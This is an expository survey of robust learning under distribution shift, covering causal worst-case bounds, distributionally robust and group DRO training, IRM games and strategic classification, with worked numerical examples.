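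The main example has ten binary causes of a binary target $Y$, and two other binary variables, $W$ and $Z$. $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden variable flips the value of $Y$ in 20% of cases. $W$ is a noisy copy of that hidden variable, almost always accurate in the two source environments but right only half the time in the target environment. $Z$ copies $Y$ in 90% of cases and $W$ in the other 10%. The mechanisms of the causes and of $W$ can change between environments, but those of $Y$ and $Z$ cannot.

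| Predictor | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the source data would use the causes and $W$, and would do little better than guessing in the target environment. The causal predictor's error is stable but high. The predictor that uses only $Z$ is nearly optimal in every environment, although it is neither causal nor the ERM solution. The theorem that causal predictors are optimal does not apply because it requires an opponent who can intervene on every non-causal feature, and the mechanism of $Z$ is fixed in this diagram.

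To find the worst case, Jalaldoust and colleagues need a way to search through all possible models, including those with complicated hidden variables. For discrete data, a finite description is enough. If a binary $X$ is the only observed cause of a binary $Y$, the hidden variables can do no more than select one of four rules for each case: $Y$ is always 0, $Y$ is always 1, $Y$ copies $X$, or $Y$ is the opposite of $X$. A model then amounts to a table of probabilities for such rules. The search looks for the tables that maximize the risk in the target environment, subject to two constraints:

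- The tables for each source environment reproduce the data from that environment.
- If the diagram has no square node for a mechanism, the probabilities of its rules are the same in the source and target environments.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum is a tight bound, meaning that some model that fits the data and the diagram attains it. But the number of rules grows so fast that a binary variable with ten binary causes has $2^{1024}$ of them. For larger problems, they therefore represent each mechanism with a neural network and use the same network in all environments where the mechanism is the same according to the diagram. They then search among the networks that fit the source data for those with the highest target risk.

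They also turn the search into a training method called causal robust optimization (CRO):

1. Find the worst target environment for the current predictor.
2. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the predictor to minimize its highest error on any dataset in the collection.
4. Repeat until the worst case stops getting noticeably worse than the errors in the collection.

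With enough data and an accurate search, CRO returns a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case risk. On Colored MNIST, the first environment it generated had colours that almost perfectly matched the labels, so the predictor learned to rely on colour. The next environment reversed the colours. Trained on both, the predictor used the shape of the digit and reached a worst-case error of about 25%, the lowest possible because a quarter of the labels are flipped. The estimated worst-case error was 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. The comparison is uneven, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because only CRO was given a diagram indicating that colour was the unstable feature.

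In the example with ten causes, CRO learned to predict from $Z$ alone, with an estimated worst-case error of 5%, but the equations allow an error of 10%. If, in a new environment, an even number of causes are always 1 and $W$ is always the opposite of the hidden variable, then $W is always the opposite of $Y$. Since $Z$ copies $W$ in 10% of cases, the predictor is wrong 10% of the time. In the same environment, the predictor that uses the causes and $W$ is always wrong, whereas the numerical search found a maximum error of about 90%. The theorem guarantees the true maximum, but a search that stops short of it gives a bound that is too low, which makes the predictor look safer than it is.

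A learner can combine such bounds with a few labeled examples from the target environment. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares a learner that uses only target examples with one that also discards every distribution the bounds rule out. The second learner had clearly lower risk when there were few examples, and the difference disappeared as the number of examples grew.

### When the diagram is wrong

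All these bounds depend on the diagram, and the effect of a mistake depends on whether the diagram allows too many changes or too few. If it has a square node for a mechanism that never changes, the search covers more models than necessary, so the bound is still valid but may be too high to be useful. In the example with ten causes, suppose the analyst is unsure about $Z$ and lets its mechanism change as well. $Z$ could then be pure noise in the target environment, so the lowest error that any predictor can guarantee rises from 10% to the causal predictor's 20%. If the mechanism of $Y$ may change too, no predictor can guarantee an error below 50%, which is the error of a coin toss.

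A missing square node is worse because it can make the guarantee false. If the mechanism of $Z$ is fixed in the diagram but $Z$ is the opposite of $Y$ in the new environment, the predictor that uses only $Z$ is wrong every time, despite a guaranteed error of at most 10%. Leaving out an arrow or a hidden confounder can also make the guarantee false, because it too removes models from the search, possibly including the true one.

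The source data can expose some of these mistakes. The diagram in the example implies that the distribution of $Z$ given $Y$ and $W$ is the same in both source environments. If it differs, no model fits both the diagram and the data. Even if it is the same, the mechanism of $Z$ may still change in the target environment, and source data cannot rule that out. Source data also cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same source distributions, such as the two graphs for heart disease when the data come from a single hospital.

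The linear theory has the same weakness in its constant $C$. If the true coefficient of $X_2$ is −2 and the analyst has assumed $C = 1$, the loss from a weight of 0.5 is $6.25\gamma'$ instead of the guaranteed $2.25\gamma'$. Ignoring the unseen direction, with a weight of zero, is still safer when shifts are large, but the loss is $4\gamma'$, four times the guaranteed $\gamma'$.

An analyst with a few candidate diagrams can compute the bound for each and use the highest, which is valid if one of the diagrams is correct. This is impractical when little is known about the diagram, since ten variables allow about $4 \times 10^{18}$ diagrams without feedback loops, before counting hidden confounders. Jalaldoust and colleagues leave bounds for partly known diagrams to future work. They also note that a diagram is hard to draw for images and text, where the causal variables are not given in advance.

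## What do game-theoretic training methods guarantee?

A causal diagram limits the opponent by listing the mechanisms that may change. When the diagram is unknown, researchers can instead limit how far the test distribution may lie from the training distribution, or restrict the opponent to mixtures of groups in the training data. Training against such an opponent is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It is a zero-sum game because the opponent gains whatever the learner loses. Other researchers set up a game among the training environments, hoping that its solution is an invariant predictor.

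### A ball around the training distribution

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study balls based on $f$-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. One member of the family is the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\tfrac12\,E_{P_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP_0}-1\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $P_0$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is a possible test distribution, and the ratio $dQ/dP_0$ is how many times more common a case is under $Q$ than in training. The robustness set contains every $Q$ with $D(Q\,\|\,P_0)\le\rho$, for a radius $\rho$ that the user chooses.

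The robust risk over the ball is a bound that requires no causal assumptions. The learner can estimate it from training data, because the opponent can only make existing cases more or less common and cannot introduce inputs that never occur in training. For the $\chi^2$ ball, Duchi and Namkoong derive

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{E_{P_0}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\right\},$$

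where $\ell$ is the loss on a case and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count, so protection against the ball amounts to better performance on the hardest cases.

In classification, however, this protection may change nothing. If a classifier errs on a fraction $p$ of the training cases, its highest error rate in the ball is

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

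up to a maximum of 1. Take the cows and camels from the first section, where the background rule errs on 17.5% of the pooled pictures and the body-shape rule on 20%. With $\rho=0.5$, their robust risks are 55.5% and 60%, so DRO prefers the background rule, just as ERM does. The ball contains distributions in which body shape is wrong for 60% of pictures, although it was right for 80% in both training environments.

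*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds for $f$-divergence balls in general. As long as the robust risk is below 1, the classifier with the lower training error also has the lower robust risk. In practice, learners train with a smooth substitute for the error rate, and Hu and colleagues show that DRO then behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which makes it more sensitive to outliers. They blame both how classification counts errors and the size of the robustness set, which lets the opponent reweight every case separately. Regression is different because training and testing usually use the same loss, so the robust predictor can usefully differ from the ERM one.

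Training against a larger ball also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong consider divergences that grow like $t^k$ when a case becomes $t$ times more common, where a smaller $k$ gives a larger ball. Halving the excess robust risk takes about four times as much data with $k=2$ and about 32 times as much with $k=1.25$. They prove that no method can substantially improve on these rates, but leave open which divergence and radius to use.

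Wasserstein balls, which limit how far probability can move from the training distribution, do allow new inputs. But *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that using a ball of radius zero is equivalent to ordinary training, while a large enough ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single possible case. The learner then has to prepare for the worst possible case.

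### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO gives the opponent fewer options. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. The opponent chooses nonnegative weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that add up to 1, and the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(\theta),$$

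where $R_g(\theta)$ is the risk in group $g$ of the predictor with parameters $\theta$. A weighted average is never higher than its largest term, so the opponent can always do its worst by putting all the weight on one group. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) observe in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, allowing all mixtures therefore adds nothing to a single-round game in which the opponent picks one training group.

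Suppose a predictor has a single parameter $\beta$, and two groups have risks $\beta^2$ and $(\beta-1)^2$. The first group supplies 90% of the training data and the second 10%. A third group, with risk $(\beta-2)^2$, does not occur in training.

| Method | $\beta$ | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Risk in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.61 |
| Group DRO | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

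Group DRO guarantees a risk of at most 0.25 on any mixture of the first two groups, but its risk on the original 90–10 mixture is higher than ERM's, 0.25 instead of 0.09. Neither method guarantees a low risk on the third group. Group DRO does better there because it happened to move $\beta$ in the right direction. If the third group's risk were $(\beta+1)^2$, ERM would have a risk of 1.21 and group DRO 2.25.

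When its groups are the two training environments for cows and camels, group DRO correctly chooses the shape rule, whose worst error is 20%, over the background rule, whose worst error is 30%. This works because the background rule already has the higher error in one of the training environments. The opponent's options are fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover people who change their behaviour in response to the predictor.

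### Solving the game

Sagawa and colleagues train the two players together. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a training example from one of the groups and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the predictor's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group has a larger weight.

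In a simplified version of this method, applied to the two-group example, the learner minimizes the weighted risk exactly in each round, and the opponent multiplies each weight by $e^{\text{risk}}$. The weight on the second group starts at 10%, rises to 20%, 31% and 40% in the first three rounds, and approaches 50%. Equal weights and $\beta=0.5$ form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

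The convergence proof uses regret, which compares a player's total loss over all the rounds with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Write $R(\theta,q)$ for the weighted risk, $\bar\theta$ and $\bar q$ for the averages of the players' choices over $T$ rounds, and $V$ for the average risk during play. The learner's regret limits how far below $V$ any fixed predictor could have been:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta,\bar q)\;\ge\;V-\frac{\text{Regret}_\theta}{T}.$$

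The opponent's regret limits how far above $V$ any fixed weights could have pushed the risk. If the risks are convex in $\theta$, the averaged predictor is at least as good as the average of the predictors, so

$$\max_q R(\bar\theta,q)\;\le\;V+\frac{\text{Regret}_q}{T}.$$

Subtracting gives

$$\max_q R(\bar\theta,q)-\min_\theta R(\theta,\bar q)\;\le\;\frac{\text{Regret}_\theta+\text{Regret}_q}{T}.$$

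The worst-group risk of $\bar\theta$ is therefore within this amount of the lowest possible. For the algorithm above, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. If there are two groups and the losses, gradients and parameters are at most 1 in size, the bound of Sagawa and colleagues guarantees an expected gap below 0.05 after about 108,000 rounds.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for learners who can draw more examples in some rounds than in others. With $m$ groups, the algorithm needs on the order of $m\log m/\epsilon^2$ examples, close to the minimum possible, to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-group risk. Going from two groups to twenty multiplies this figure by about 43.

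These proofs depend on convexity, which neural networks lack. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar game to train language models. It proves the regret bound for convex problems, but for deep networks it treats the bound as a guiding principle, on the condition that the learner's updates have low regret. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) also assumes low regret for the learner and proves it only for the opponent. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends the game by letting the opponent also alter the examples within each group, but its analysis covers only convergence to stationary points, where small changes to the parameters bring no improvement. Such a point may not be the best predictor.

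In a convex problem, training on some fixed reweighting of the data gives the same predictor as DRO, as the 50–50 weights do in the example. This equivalence can also fail without convexity. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex loss on two data points for which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.

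### When a network fits every group

A large neural network can often classify all its training examples correctly, with a training loss close to zero in every group. The average loss, which ERM minimizes, and the maximum group loss, which group DRO minimizes, are then both close to zero, even if the network has merely memorized the examples in the smallest groups.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of pictures of water and land birds, each pasted onto a water or land background that usually matches the bird. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The table shows percent accuracy on new examples from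 the worst group.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group in training | 56 of 4,795 | 1,387 of 162,770 | 1,521 of 206,175 |
| ERM, near-perfect fit | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, near-perfect fit | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Stopping training early prevented a perfect fit, so training involved trade-offs between groups, and the choice of objective made a large difference. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets.

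The early-stopping rows somewhat overstate group DRO's advantage, since early stopping hurt ERM on the image datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8% on the image datasets and 66.4% on MultiNLI, while group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. Sampling all groups equally often, with no opponent, gave 88.0% and 83.3% on the image datasets but only 64.8% on MultiNLI.

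Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test examples in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and the user chooses $C$. This term is ten times as large for a group of 56 examples as for a group of 5,600. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The term is a rule of thumb for the error from small samples, and the convergence theorem does not bound that error.

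### Extrapolating beyond the mixtures

Group DRO fails on Colored MNIST. In the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly in 80% and 90% of cases, while shape does so in 75%. Group DRO therefore relies on colour, which predicts the label correctly in only 10% of cases in the test environment.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the opponent use negative weights. The weights still add up to 1, but each can be as low as $-\alpha$. With $m$ environments, the highest weighted risk is

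$$(1+m\alpha)\max_e R_e-\alpha\sum_e R_e.$$

On Colored MNIST, this is $0.2+0.1\alpha$ for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the learner switches to shape once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. With $\alpha=7$, the opponent gives the 80% environment a weight of 8 and the 90% environment a weight of −7. The resulting distribution is exactly the test environment, where colour matches the label in $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$ of cases.

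Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this opponent also has only a finite number of useful options. It chooses which environment to treat as the worst and gives all the others a weight of $-\alpha$. These options still differ from the training environments, which is why the Colored MNIST result changes. In the example with risks $\beta^2$ and $(\beta-1)^2$, extrapolation makes no difference, because the learner picks $\beta=0.5$ for every $\alpha$ and the third group's risk remains 2.25.

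When some environments have negative weights, their weighted mixture may not be a probability distribution. For instance, an input that occurs only in an environment with negative weight gets a negative probability. The objective is then not the risk in any possible environment, so minimizing it guarantees nothing about the risk in a real one.

In practice, Krueger and colleagues preferred to minimize the sum of the training risks plus a penalty on their variance. They prove that equal risks can identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if the features include all the causes of the target, the target is always equally hard to predict from its causes, and the data include three different interventions on each feature. An example with a single cause shows why three are necessary. If $Y=bX+\varepsilon$ and the learner predicts $b'X$, fixing $X$ at $x$ gives a mean squared error of $(b-b')^2x^2$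 plus the noise variance. The errors at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ are equal for any $b'$, but with a third value they are all equal only if $b'=b$.

When the condition about difficulty fails, the penalty can favor a rule that isn't causal. In the three-variable example with noise variances of 10 and 20 in the two environments, the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20, so the method penalizes it. The rule $\hat Y=X_2$, which uses an effect of the target, has an error of exactly 1 in both environments. Krueger and colleagues found that their method did poorly in such cases, where IRM has an advantage.

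On Colored MNIST, the variance penalty reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM, though some results in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, the penalty and ERM scored within one percentage point of each other on each of four image benchmarks, including a version of Colored MNIST.

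### A game with many rounds

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that single-round games are too pessimistic, since nature does not usually pick the worst environment on purpose. They study a repeated game instead. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, the opponent chooses a mixture of the original environments, and the learner sees that mixture before choosing again. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

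$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta),$$

where $f_t(\beta)$ is the risk of predictor $\beta$ in round $t$.

In this game, ERM is the strategy of always playing the predictor with the lowest total risk on the environments seen so far. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, ERM's regret grows no faster than $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this rate is minimax-optimal: unless a single predictor is optimal in all the environments, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth, even if it is given all the environments in advance.

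In the two-group example, ERM sets $\beta$ to the average weight that the second group has had so far. Round $t$ adds $(\text{gap})^2/t$ to its regret, where the gap is the distance between ERM's $\beta$ and the best $\beta$ for the new environment. The gap is at most 1, so the total regret after 1,000 rounds is at most about 7.5, or 0.0075 per round.

A guarantee of low regret is much weaker than a bound on the risk in the next environment. Suppose the first group appears in 99 rounds and the second group appears in round 100. ERM has settled on $\beta=0$, so its risk in round 100 is 1, the highest possible in either group for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The best fixed predictor in hindsight, $\beta=0.01$, has a total risk of 0.99, so ERM's regret is only 0.01. A group DRO learner that played $\beta=0.5$ in every round would have a regret of about 24, although its risk never exceeded 0.25.

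Regret can also be low while risk is high. If the two groups alternate, every fixed predictor has an average risk of at least 0.25, so a learner can match the best of them and still have high risk. The learner also has to see labeled data from each new environment and retrain. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose regret to supplement single-round guarantees, not replace them. If environments are drawn at random from a fixed population, low regret does ensure that the learner's average risk approaches that of the best fixed predictor.

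Extrapolation makes the repeated game harder. Let the environments have risks $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\beta^2/2$ and allow weights down to −1. The opponent can then create the loss

$$2\beta^2-\left(\beta^4+\tfrac12\beta^2\right)=1.5\,\beta^2-\beta^4.$$

If the learner plays $|\beta|<1$, the opponent uses this loss, which is not negative there. Otherwise the opponent uses $\beta^2$, which is at least 1. If the opponent has used $\beta^2$ in at least half the rounds, the fixed choice $\beta=0$ would have had zero loss. If it has used $\beta^2$ less often, $\beta=2$ would have had a loss of −10 in most rounds and 4 in the rest. Either way, the learner's average regret is at least 0.5 per round, however many rounds are played. An ordinary loss cannot average −10 over any real population, so this proof relies on an opponent who can choose environments that cannot exist.

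Achieving regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is NP-hard even against a weaker opponent who has to fix the whole sequence in advance. The proof encodes a graph in the losses. The lowest achievable loss is one divided by the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, so a learner with low regret could be used to estimate that size, which is itself NP-hard. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the gap between mixtures and extrapolation as exponential, but NP-hardness alone does not prove this.

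Extrapolation would be much less difficult if computation were unlimited. It would still raise the lowest achievable regret from order $\log T$ to order $\sqrt T$, and a variant of ERM that adds random noise to the total risk before minimizing it attains this rate. But the variant needs a subroutine that can minimize non-convex functions, and this minimization is the computationally difficult step.

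### A game among the training environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, make each training environment a player. As in IRM, a representation $\Phi$ turns inputs into features. Each environment $e$ owns a classifier $w^e$, and all of them use the average

$$\bar w=\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^{n}w^e,$$

where $n$ is the number of environments. Each player adjusts its own classifier to minimize the risk of the average in its own environment.

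The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose that at some equilibrium a classifier $w'$ had a lower risk than $\bar w$ in environment $e$. That player could switch to

$$n\,w'-\sum_{q\ne e}w^q,$$

which would turn the average into $w'$ and lower its own risk. But no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so $\bar w$ must already be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's definition of invariance. Conversely, if $\bar w$ is optimal everywhere, nobody has a reason to switch. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, and it covers nonlinear classifiers.

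Because of this equivalence, the game also has IRM's weaknesses. With too few environments, a combination of spurious features can look invariant, and a predictor based on it is then also an equilibrium.

The game may also have no equilibrium. In the two-group example, one player does best when the average of the two players' choices is 0, and the other when it is 1. If both start at 0, the second player moves to 2, the first moves to −2, the second moves to 4, and so on. The choices grow in size without limit while the average alternates between 0 and 1.

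Something similar happened in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy began to oscillate on Colored Fashion MNIST, a comparable dataset with pictures of clothes. They trained by best response, in which the players take turns improving their classifiers. This procedure isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in this kind of game. One environment kept pushing the average classifier towards using colour, and the other kept pushing it away. The simpler version of the method uses the raw input instead of a representation. The best classifier of the raw input differs between the two environments, so the game has no equilibrium when the classifiers are unrestricted.

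Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when the accuracy dropped below a threshold, because the predictor relied less on colour at those moments. They chose the threshold by looking at the accuracy curve. On Colored MNIST, the simpler version of their method had a test accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 62.8% for IRM and 10.5% for ERM, and its accuracy varied less between runs than IRM's. The equilibrium theorem does not explain this result, since the stopping rule picked a point on a cycle. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) noted in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that no approximation of IRM, including this one, generally beat well-tuned ERM.

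### Bounding the coefficients

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) makes use of the lack of an equilibrium. In its game, each of two environments is a player that chooses a linear predictor, and the shared predictor is the sum of the two. Without limits on the coefficients, an equilibrium exists only if the best least-squares coefficients are the same in both environments. If every coefficient must stay between $-W$ and $W$, an equilibrium always exists.

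With $W=2$, the player whose best total is 0 lowers its coefficient to the limit of −2, and the player whose best total is 1 raises its coefficient to the limit of 2, so the total is 0. In general, the total is zero if the best coefficients for the two environments have opposite signs, and otherwise it is whichever of the two is closer to zero. The table compares this with ERM on an equal mix of the environments, for a feature that has the same variance in both and is uncorrelated with the others.

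| Best coefficient in environment 1 | Best coefficient in environment 2 | ERM | Bounded game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 |

The rule penalizes disagreement, unlike group DRO, which would balance the two risks. In the example with optima at 0 and 1, the bounded game yields 0, which has a risk of 1 in the second group.

The main theorem compares the game's coefficients with the ideal ones, which are the causal coefficients for the causes and zero for everything else. Apart from coincidences, the game's solution is closer to the ideal than ERM's, whatever the mix of the two environments. If all the spurious coefficients have opposite signs in the two environments, it is exactly the ideal. The theorem assumes that:

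- the model is linear, and the causal coefficients are the same in both environments;
- the other features are related to the target only through hidden confounders and are not effects of it;
- these spurious features are uncorrelated with one another and with the causes, and their best coefficients differ between the environments;
- $W$ is at least as large as every coefficient that either environment would choose on its own.

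Under these assumptions, best response also converges. It requires solving at most $2W/\Delta$ least-squares problems, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two coefficients that disagree. With $W=2$ and $\Delta=0.4$, it requires solving at most ten.

A predictor can have coefficients closer to the ideal ones and still have unbounded risk. In the second row of the table, the game's predictor has a coefficient of 0.2 on the spurious feature. If that feature shifts by 10 while the target stays the same, the squared error rises by 4, compared with 16 for ERM and 0 for the causal predictor. Larger shifts raise the game's error without limit.

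The assumption that spurious features are uncorrelated excludes many of the cases where IRM fails, but in some of them the game still ignores the spurious features. In the earlier example, two spurious features have means $2y$ and 0 in one environment and 0 and $2y$ in the other, and IRM selects their sum. If the players fit $y$ by least squares, the bounded game has a single equilibrium, which gives the invariant feature a weight of 0.5 and the spurious features zero weight. But if the spurious features have means $2y$ and $y$ in one environment and $y$ and $2y$ in the other, there is an equilibrium that gives all three features a weight of 0.2.

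Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar also tested the game on data where the second feature was an effect of the target, a case the theorem does not cover. The ideal coefficients were 1 and 0. The game's coefficients were 0.95 and 0.05, IRM's were 0.63 and 0.44, and ERM's were 0.34 and 0.67. With ten features and more than 400 examples, the game was the most accurate method or close to it.

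## What if people change their behaviour in response to the predictor?

People may change their own data to get what they want from a predictor, such as a loan or a job. Unlike the opponents in the previous section, they usually don't want the predictor to fail. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a case from American credit scoring. Scoring models traditionally counted a credit card in an applicant's favour even if the applicant was only an authorized user of someone else's account, so "credit repair" companies began charging applicants $1,000 to $2,000 to add them to a stranger's old, well-kept account. Brevoort, Avery and Canner estimated in 2013 that one such account lifts 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit segment, although it does not change how they repay.

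In strategic classification, the learner moves first by publishing a predictor $f$. Each person then replaces their features $x$ with the features $x'$ that maximize

$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. The learner wants a low error on the altered features. A game in which one player commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. It need not be zero-sum, since a creditworthy applicant and a bank both gain from a correct approval.

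*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a broader framework, of the same name, for any case where the data distribution depends on the deployed model, even if nobody is trying to game the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road out of a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the road is no longer the fastest.

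### Stable and optimal predictors

Once a predictor $f$ is in use, the data follow a distribution $P_f$. A predictor is performatively optimal if it minimizes $R(f; P_f)$, its risk after people respond to it. It is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower risk on $P_f$, so that retraining on the new data returns the same predictor.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal predictors with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature $X$ is $1$ or $-1$, the predicted probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Under squared loss, the stable choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the stable predictor forecasts heads with probability 75%, which matches the true probability.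 The optimal predictor forecasts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but its expected squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because exaggerating the forecast makes the outcome more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

Stability is easy to check, because the learner only has to collect data under the current predictor and retrain. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give the learner no reason to change the predictor, even if a better one exists. Optimality is much harder to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the learner would have to know how every other predictor would perform on the distribution that deploying it would produce.

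Retraining does not always reach a stable point. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the predictor move the distribution only slightly. If the loss also changes at a limited rate as the data change, every stable point lies close to every optimal one.

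*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids assumptions about how people respond by using random mixtures of predictors. In the alternating example, a learner could predict 0.5 or 0.499 at random. The outcome is then 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and no fixed prediction does noticeably better on those data than the mixture. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments.

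### A worked example

In the two-feature model, $X_1$ causes $Y$, while $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise and a shift $a$. Suppose people know that the predictor is $(1-w)X_1 + wX_2$. Half of them want a high prediction and half want a low one, and shifting $X_2$ by $a$ costs a person $a^2/2$. Someone who wants a high prediction gains $wa$, so they maximize $wa - a^2/2$ and choose $a = w$. Someone who wants a low prediction chooses $a = -w$. Either way the shift changes the prediction by $w^2$ in size, which adds $w^4$ to the expected squared error:

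$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + w^4.$$

The minimum is at the solution of $2w^3 + 2w = 1$, which is about 0.42.

| Predictor | Weight on $X_2$ | Error if nobody responds | Error after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Optimal | 0.42 | 0.512 | 0.544 |
| Stable | 0.45 | 0.504 | 0.547 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.5625 |

Each time a learner retrains on the shifted data, it replaces the weight $w$ with $1/(2+w^2)$. Starting from 0.5, the weight goes to 0.444, then 0.455, and settles at 0.453. That is slightly too high, because retraining treats the current shifts as fixed, when a lower weight would give people less reason to shift $X_2$.

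The causal predictor is unaffected by manipulation of $X_2$, but its error is almost twice that of the optimal predictor, because these people stop when a further shift would leave them worse off.

If everyone wanted a high prediction, their response would do no harm. They would all shift $X_2$ by $w$, and the learner could subtract $w^2$ from each prediction and return to an error of 0.5 with $w = 0.5$.

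### Changing a cause and changing the prediction

Suppose people can also change $X_1$. Raising it by 1 raises $Y$ by 1, which raises $X_2$ by 1. The prediction and the outcome increase equally, so the error stays the same. Changing $X_2$ directly affects the prediction but not the outcome. To predict the error after people respond, the learner therefore needs game theory to work out which features they will change and a causal model to work out how those changes affect the outcome.

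*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses this distinction to define improvement and gaming. A predictor incentivizes improvement if people's responses raise the average outcome, and gaming otherwise. The paper's running example is a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If skill leads to contributions and not the reverse, extra contributions only make applicants look more skilled.

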